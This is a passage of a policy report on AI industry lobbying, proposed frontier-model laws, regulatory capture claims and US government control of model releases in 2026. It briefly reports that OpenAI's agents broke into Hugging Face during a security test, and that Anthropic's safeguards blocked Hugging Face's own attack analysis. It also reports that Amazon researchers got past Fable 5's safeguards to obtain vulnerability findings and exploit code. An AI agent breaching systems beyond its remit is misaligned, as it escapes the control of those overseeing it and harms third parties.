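For change, Yew and Judge concentrate on evaluations, the tests that developers use to find out whether a model is dangerous. In their safety policies, developers promise to add certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of capability, and they present the tests as rigorous enough to support these promises. When legislators propose binding rules, however, the companies argue that the science is "nascent", as described earlier. Governments and universities then help the science to mature, often with the companies'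 money, and their involvement lends credibility to the voluntary system while the binding rules are delayed.

This description is fair, and the position is convenient for the companies, but it isn't necessarily inconsistent. A test could be good enough for a company's own policy but not for a statute, because a company can correct a bad test within weeks, whereas a legislature might take years. Yew and Judge don't claim that evaluations or other safety techniques are ineffective, or that companies are insincere about them. They infer the techniques' regulatory function mostly from company statements and policy documents, which would look much the same if the companies were right about the science.

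Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". That fits their argument, but it also fits a policy aimed at more dangerous models that did not exist yet. The evidence would be stronger if a voluntary policy never required its company to give anything up.

The research also includes a case in which a company got something close to what it asked for. In 2021 Google urged the EU to make clear that the AI Act didn't cover open-source software, because it was so important to innovation. The final law exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the law's prohibitions or transparency duties. This is better evidence of influence than a count of news stories, but Google wasn't the only beneficiary, and others may have persuaded the legislators.

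California and New York passed laws on frontier models despite companies' voluntary promises, but governments still find such promises attractive. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), executives from six companies agreed at the White House on 29 September 2026 to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called the deal "morally binding". Yew and Judge would presumably see this as the outcome they warned about, though it could also be a first step towards a law.

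### Money for and against regulation

Companies that lobby the US government have to report what they spend on it. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight put their combined total at about $7.5 million, which is more than the sum of those figures. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of a tax-law definition of lobbying, which the other two don't use. The watchdog calculated that the three companies' combined spending had risen 61% in a year.

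AI developers still spend less on lobbying than older technology companies, but they are catching up. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, slightly more than the three companies' own figures combined. According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Spending by Google and Microsoft had hardly changed from previous years, while Anthropic's had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled.

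The filings also list the subjects each company lobbied on. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, Anthropic's subjects included export controls, children's online safety, and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's included copyright, safety oversight, cybersecurity tests of frontier models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. But companies don't have to disclose which side they took, so the filings don't show whether money was spent to strengthen a safety bill or to defeat it.

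Campaign spending is much larger and shows more clearly what the donors want. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest in AI is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 and raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. That is more than three times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group wants one national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that its affiliated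 nonprofit has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws.

A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Public First Action's funds at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. This figure isn't directly comparable with Leading the Future's total. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on condition that the money not go towards elections. Still, Infobae quotes an advocate who complains that all the money is on the side of no regulation, which is hard to reconcile with Public First's existence.

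The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries, according to Sledge's count of federal records. They spent about $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had backed AI regulation. Leading the Future's network opposed Bores, who lost and blamed AI "oligarchs".

AI super PAC networks seem to care more about a candidate's position on AI than about party. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. An ad from Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate praised a Utah candidate who had "fought back against MAGA". Another ad called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom Leading the Future also supported, a "MAGA warrior".

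It's unclear what effect this spending had on AI rules. Bores's defeat could have had other causes, and it did not itself change any rule. It may have frightened other legislators away from AI bills, but nobody has measured that. The networks' record of wins is also weak evidence of influence, because a group that backs likely winners will win often anyway. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, and that the largest network mostly spent in safe seats before the general election. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had pulled back because the public had turned against AI, which suggests that voters still limit what the industry can achieve by spending.

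### Weak rules or excluded rivals?

Measuring influence properly requires comparing what companies asked for with what the final rules contained. Researchers have done this for other American regulators, with mixed results. Tran and colleagues cite several studies that found businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules, and computational studies that found at best a weak link between commenters' requests and the outcome. In one analysis of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Many AI dockets have not led to regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the companies' requests.

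The evidence is therefore stronger on what companies push for than on how much they succeed. They mostly push for weaker rules. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared that outcome, all the narratives in Birhane and colleagues' articles lead to it, and the best-funded super PAC wants to displace state laws. There is much weaker evidence that companies use safety rules to shut out rivals.

Some of that imbalance may come from the methods. Of the three experts who discussed competition with Wei and colleagues, one thought AI companies weren't trying to build regulatory barriers yet because they had not managed to commercialise their products, a reason that may no longer hold. Birhane and colleagues have no separate mechanism for a company that asks for a strict rule to hurt its competitors, so their coders would have had to file such a case under lobbying or perhaps "ethics washing". Studies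 based on interviews or submitted comments also miss startups that never got going.

A company that wanted to exclude rivals through regulation would probably support regulation in public, so lobbying totals and counts of anti-regulation arguments are poor ways to identify such a company. The text of its proposals would reveal more, and both Anthropic and OpenAI put forward proposals in 2026.

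## Would the rules that leading AI companies ask for shut out rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting startups. By its own account, Anthropic did advocate for two of those laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The accusation is easier to check now because Anthropic has put much more of what it wants in writing.

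In June 2026 Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which lists duties it thinks governments should impose on the largest developers. The next month, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described this as a reversal and noted that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the California bills it now endorsed.

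A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In October the news outlet Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. On 30 November Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining five principles for legislation.

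Sacks answered the September essay with "go ahead". In his post, quoted in Townhall (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He said that if they demanded their preferred rules first, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

### Who would have to comply?

A rule doesn't directly raise costs for firms it doesn't cover, so the effect on rivals depends largely on which firms each law covers. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature first passed RAISE with a test based on how much a developer spent on computing power, but later amended the test to match California's.

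Anthropic's framework has a lower computing threshold and a different financial test. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill has two tiers.

| Text | Training operations | Financial test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, main duties | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million a year |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million a year |
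| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | AI revenue over $500 million a year, or AI research spending over $1 billion a year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over three years |

None of these tests would cover a typical startup. OpenAI also wants to spare startups, small developers and researchers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), though OpenAI didn't name a federal bill that would do so. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that an earlier Anthropic proposal would have applied from about $100 million in annual revenue. Anthropic has since raised that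 threshold fivefold, which a company trying to burden its smaller rivals would be unlikely to do.

Anthropic's financial test applies to companies with either high revenue or high spending, so it would cover a newcomer that has no product yet but spends more than $1 billion a year on research. The main duties in SB 53 would not apply to that newcomer until it had revenue. Such a company might be able to challenge Anthropic, but it could also afford to comply.

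The commentator Erick Erickson, in a column for Townhall, warns that if Congress ties approval to model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not." This gets the thresholds backwards. They determine who has duties, and a startup below them has nothing to clear. (Erickson says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote most of the column.)

The serious flaw in the computing thresholds is that they miss some models that advance the frontier, not that they shut out rivals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a statement the company published on 4 December 2026, that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those models don't count as frontier models under SB 53, RAISE or the FRONTIER Act.

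Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained at least one model above the threshold. But some duties apply to individual models. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a public report on each new frontier model, and the smaller Claude models would not need one. A rival that had never trained a model above the threshold would not be covered at all, however capable its models were.

The FRONTIER Act would also make the flaw hard to fix, because it lets the official in charge raise the thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more models, both its own and other companies', and its framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. A threshold of 10²⁶ is a poor way to keep out competitors and a poor safety rule, because it exempts the most efficient competitors.

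### Who audits, and who pays?

Erickson's better argument is that audits are a fixed cost, while legal liability grows with what a product does. The exemptions deal with most of this problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety policies, and would pay fees to fund a federal register. Only very large developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether those policies are good enough.

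In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the pseudonymous commentator amuseonx worries about the supply of auditors rather than their price. If only a few organisations qualify and each review takes months, the shortage could have the same effect as a ban. That is a reasonable worry about any licensing scheme, but under this bill only companies that had passed both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to wait for a licensed auditor. Those are mostly the incumbents, although a challenger that passed both thresholds would also have to wait while it was still growing fast.

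Anthropic's draft bill is looser. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, objected that because the draft doesn't require auditors to have a government licence, they would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

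Anthropic had already warned of "evaluator shopping" in its June framework. It suggested licences, a common industry fund to pay evaluators, and, in high-stakes cases, assigning evaluators to companies at random. The draft bill was therefore weaker than the company's own advice. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company was still considering the options. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing that government agencies or licensed third parties carry out the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

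Bullock and amuseonx are pulling in opposite directions here. Strict licences keep out bad auditors, but they also make auditors scarce.

### Are the evaluators independent?

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting "employee-like access", and named METR as an example. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR gets part of its funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic. His wife is Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister. The article adds that METR claims to take no money from AI companies. If this is right, the alleged tie is a family connection to one of METR's funders, not a payment from Anthropic. How much it matters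 depends on whether Karnofsky still had any say over the grants.

The link through investors may be more important. Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic. Erickson claims that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first big funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement of the round listed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor and Moskovitz as one of several others. Both men have a conflict of interest, because they have funded AI safety groups while holding a stake in Anthropic and could profit from rules that those groups recommend. But they may have invested in Anthropic because they already cared about safety, and the funding records alone don't show whether safety or profit motivated them.

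The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. That would be a much more direct financial tie than anything critics allege about METR. A firm with that much revenue at stake has a reason not to upset its client, even if no single payment depends on a favourable finding. A rule that only forbids paying for results would not address this problem, but the common fund in Anthropic's June framework would reduce it.

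These ties are a good reason to doubt that an evaluator would be tough on Anthropic, but an evaluator would shut out Anthropic's rivals only by being too tough on them. METR investigated OpenAI's agents after the break-in at Hugging Face, but neither Sacks's post nor The American Conservative's article identifies anything unfair in METR's findings.

### Who could stop a model?

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other federal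 agency could suspend it.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below this bar, and that the draft leaves out harms such as AI-powered fraud. Cimino answered, correctly, that the figures come directly from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks developers must plan for, while Anthropic's draft would make them a condition for stopping a model, which is a much more demanding use.

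The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard this standard is to meet. Amodei gave it as one of two reasons for slowing down, though he acknowledged that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. A judge might not call such a risk imminent before that swarm existed.

Many safety advocates disliked the draft, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, thought the draft would protect people less against catastrophe than existing law does. Calvin pointed out that the judge would have to consider how restricting a model would harm its developer, but not the harm of leaving the model unrestricted. States would also lose the power to suspend a model themselves.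 Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable", with better access for auditors than the FRONTIER Act offers, but found it weaker than that bill on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns.

Anthropic had a reason of its own to want a high bar for emergency powers. CNA notes that the Pentagon banned the company in February 2026, and that in June the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock conceded that weaker emergency powers might make sense to someone who doesn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. In Mowshowitz's later post on Cimino's reply, Cimino says the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. The clause would protect Anthropic from the government, but it would protect any other covered developer in the same way, including Anthropic's rivals.

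OpenAI's request is closer to a licence in one respect, because it includes "pre-deployment evaluation gates", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. If a developer had to pass such a gate before release, whoever controlled the gate could delay a competitor. OpenAI's proposed rules would apply only to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, so they could delay Anthropic or Google but not a small startup.

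### What would happen to state laws?

In its June framework, Anthropic opposed preempting state laws unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. But its October draft bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than state law, which would mean it did not meet Anthropic's own condition for preemption.

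Cimino conceded part of this and promised to change the language. Cimino wrote that Anthropic wanted "scalpel-like" preemption, but that some members of Congress would not pass a bill unless it constrained regulation at the state or federal level. In the November essay, Amodei asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. That request is the clearest sign that criticism changed what the company asked for, though an essay commits it to less than a bill would.

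The texts also contradict one of Sacks's complaints, that the companies want an approval process that "supersedes product liability". The June framework would not give developers immunity for complying with federal rules, and the November essay also keeps ordinary liability for harm. The draft bill is weaker evidence against the complaint because, as Calvin objected, it would take an important power from state courts, which could award damages but couldn't stop a dangerous model.

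OpenAI's position on state laws is less clear. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the company promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. But OpenAI's president helps fund the super PAC campaign against such laws, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

### Open-weight models and Chinese competitors

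The American Conservative suspects that open-weight models are the real target of Amodei's proposals, because they may be the greatest long-term threat to companies that sell access to closed models. Open models can help with safety as well as threaten it. According to the magazine, Hugging Face had to use GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse an attack on its systems because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work.

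OpenAI has said that national rules should not restrict open models, but the developer duties in Anthropic's framework make no exception for them. As a penalty in extreme cases, the government could order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which the maker of an open-weight model can't do. A large open-weight developer might therefore have to be more cautious before release than a closed one. That could put it at a competitive disadvantage, although the disadvantage would come from a real difference in risk.

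Amodei's proposals on China are the clearest attempt in his programme to hold back competitors. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres, and act more firmly against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs. These measures would raise Chinese developers' costs or deny them things they need, so Anthropic would face less competition. Amodei's public reason is that democracies must not fall behind authoritarian states, which many people with no stake in Anthropic also believe. Still, export controls are better evidence than audits that Anthropic asks for policies that hurt its rivals.

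### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to compete less. In September Amodei acknowledged that some coordination on the pace of AI would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The American Conservative quotes his request for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety, and says the result would be a cartel.

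Critics argue that frontier developers spend enormous sums partly because they fear a competitor will overtake them. They say that if all developers agreed to slow down, each could spend less without that risk, and customers would wait longer for better products. Amodei's own essay gives the critics some support, since it says that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An exemption for small firms doesn't answer this objection. The American Conservative recalls that during the Depression the president of General Electric, Gerard Swope, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high but exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees.

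Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but has a similar worry. Karpf notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and doubts that its chief executive should be trusted with so much power over the pace.

Sacks would have the leading companies slow down on their own, and Anthropic has shown that this is possible. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also plans to test a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones.

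But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times what Anthropic plans to try alone. The difference suggests how much a company will give up while its competitors carry on. Erickson puts the lead of the best closed models over open ones at about four months. If only the leaders waited 90 days, they could lose about three-quarters of that lead. This is a sensible reason to want a law, but it also means the law would protect the leaders from being overtaken while they wait.

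The leaders might lose the most, though, compared with having no rule. Sacks notes that the companies say their lead is widening because their models help build the next generation. If they're right, a limit on using models this way would hold them back more than anyone else.

The scope of a waiver therefore matters a great deal, because companies that agree on release dates are agreeing to compete less, while those that only tell each other about an escaped agent are not. If Congress or an agency set the waiting period, roughly as Amodei proposed in November, the companies wouldn't need to negotiate it themselves. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should also set voluntary standards together in the meantime, because laws take time. That leaves some of the antitrust problem in place.

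### Does this amount to capture?

To make the charge stick, Sacks would need evidence of influence, of a departure from the public interest, of gain and of intent.

There is little evidence so far that AI companies have influenced the rules. Anthropic supported SB 53 and RAISE, but both laws exempt more companies from their main duties than Anthropic's earlier proposal would have. Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft by early December 2026. Companies are still trying to influence the outcome. For example, amuseonx cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists back provisions of the FRONTIER Act.

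The claim that these safety rules would shut out small firms is mostly wrong, because the texts leave small firms alone. The complaint that the rules are too weak is stronger. Anthropic's draft would have replaced some state laws while making it hard for anyone to stop a dangerous model, and people who want strict rules objected most. Many of them also find Amodei's public proposals too weak. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Congressman Ro Khanna wants a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar is calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

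Anthropic would gain from the draft, mainly through fewer overlapping state rules and protection against sudden government orders. But it would also have to accept outside evaluators and publish regular risk reports, and it would face penalties that grow with its revenue. Anthropic's intent is harder to establish. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. A company that only wanted weak regulation would have had little reason to oppose the ban.

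Anthropic's critics also have interests. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Meta as the most aggressive backers of that ban, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. According to a report that Mowshowitz quotes, Meta later put $65 million into politics for the 2026 midterms, then withdrew $25 million of it. Sacks's profession also depends on startups that would rather not face new rules. Neither the critics' arguments nor Anthropic's proposals are wrong just because the people making them have interests.

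The charge could still turn out to be right about the antitrust waiver. Letting the leading companies agree on when to train or release models would clearly benefit them and harm their customers, and Anthropic is already on record asking for such a waiver.

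## How far does the United States government control the release of AI models?

Within a few months in 2026, while Congress considered the bills that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted, the executive branch forced two AI models offline, persuaded OpenAI to delay a third, and took a growing part in choosing who gets new models first. Congress had never given it a specific power to approve AI models, so officials improvised one from a voluntary programme and an export law meant for other things.

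### From Mythos to the unpublished framework

Anthropic itself decided to impose the first restriction of the year. In April it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, Mythos reportedly found flaws that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used systems.

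President Trump's order of 2 June was largely a response to Mythos. As printed in the Federal Register, it directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to other "trusted partners", and officials can help choose those partners. Just Security points out that the order never defines a trusted partner. The 30 days also end when the model is released to partners, not to the public, so its release could stay limited to those partners indefinitely.

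Anthropic released two new models a week later, on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

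At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

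Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The same day, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited release. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the "green light" for a broad launch, as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

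Later that month, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) could still not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a participating developer could share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The framework leaves out open models, according to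 Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### How a voluntary programme becomes binding

The June order has no penalties. It disclaims any licensing requirement and invokes no statute that would let officials punish a developer for staying out of the programme. The pressure on developers comes from export law, which applies whether or not a company has joined.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence to export a particular product. The letter takes effect at once, can be confidential, and needs no public consultation. The bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Once it had used one against an Anthropic model, any developer that received an informal request from the government had to consider what might happen if it refused. OpenAI's decision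 on GPT-5.6 came two weeks after the Anthropic letter.

De facto licensing can work this way, without officials issuing an order. The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every later release. OpenAI described its own decision as the quickest route to wider access while it and the government worked out a repeatable process. Both accounts can be true, since a company may cooperate willingly and also know the consequences of refusing. The release of GPT-5.6 fits the definition of de facto licensing, but it is only one release.

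The legal basis for the letter was shaky. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the bureau to require a licence if a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

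The second provision is an odd basis for a ban that also covered foreigners with no apparent link to military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

A more basic question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export at all. The regulations treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's trained parameters would probably count, but an ordinary user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the parameters. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.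 In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

The government has two possible replies. The first is that access lets a foreign laboratory obtain some of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this weak, because a skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rules don't treat giving that software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The second is that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this makes the government's authority at least plausible. This argument supports a ban on certain answers much better than a ban on the whole model, unless the safeguards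 that block those answers don't work.

A company in Anthropic's position can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Suing is difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A challenger has to show instead that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Nor can a challenger rely on the June order, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

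Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court therefore ruled on whether using a model is an export. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

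Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls on two of its models. In a letter that DW describes, Lutnick listed the company's commitments: to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments. The emergency controls thus led to continuing obligations that also cover future models.

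### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration's conflict with Anthropic began before Fable existed. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to drop its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

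On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If the company refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

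Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By then the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Its remaining argument was that the company could not be trusted because it had criticised the department in the press.

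The court also considered that officials had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the company's restrictions on military use were already in place, and that just after the ban they were still negotiating a contract with the company they were treating as a saboteur. The court accepted that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked, but it rejected the much broader punishment.

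The court ruled against Anthropic in the second case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that in April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to pause the other designation during "an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one and rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

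Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive didn't matter.

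The ruling could affect far more than one contract dispute because developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the government could treat an ordinary safety measure as grounds for excluding a supplier. A court might limit the ruling to refusals that interfere with something the military needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had challenged the decision by mid-November. For now, the California injunction remains in force, but so does the other designation, and the Pentagon can stop contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

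### Could the government use approval to control what models say?

In July 2025 the White House released an AI action plan with three executive orders (law firm Wiley, *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*, 2025). One of them, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. The order covers only government purchases, but a developer may not want to maintain separate models for the government and the public, so the order could still influence which models the public gets.

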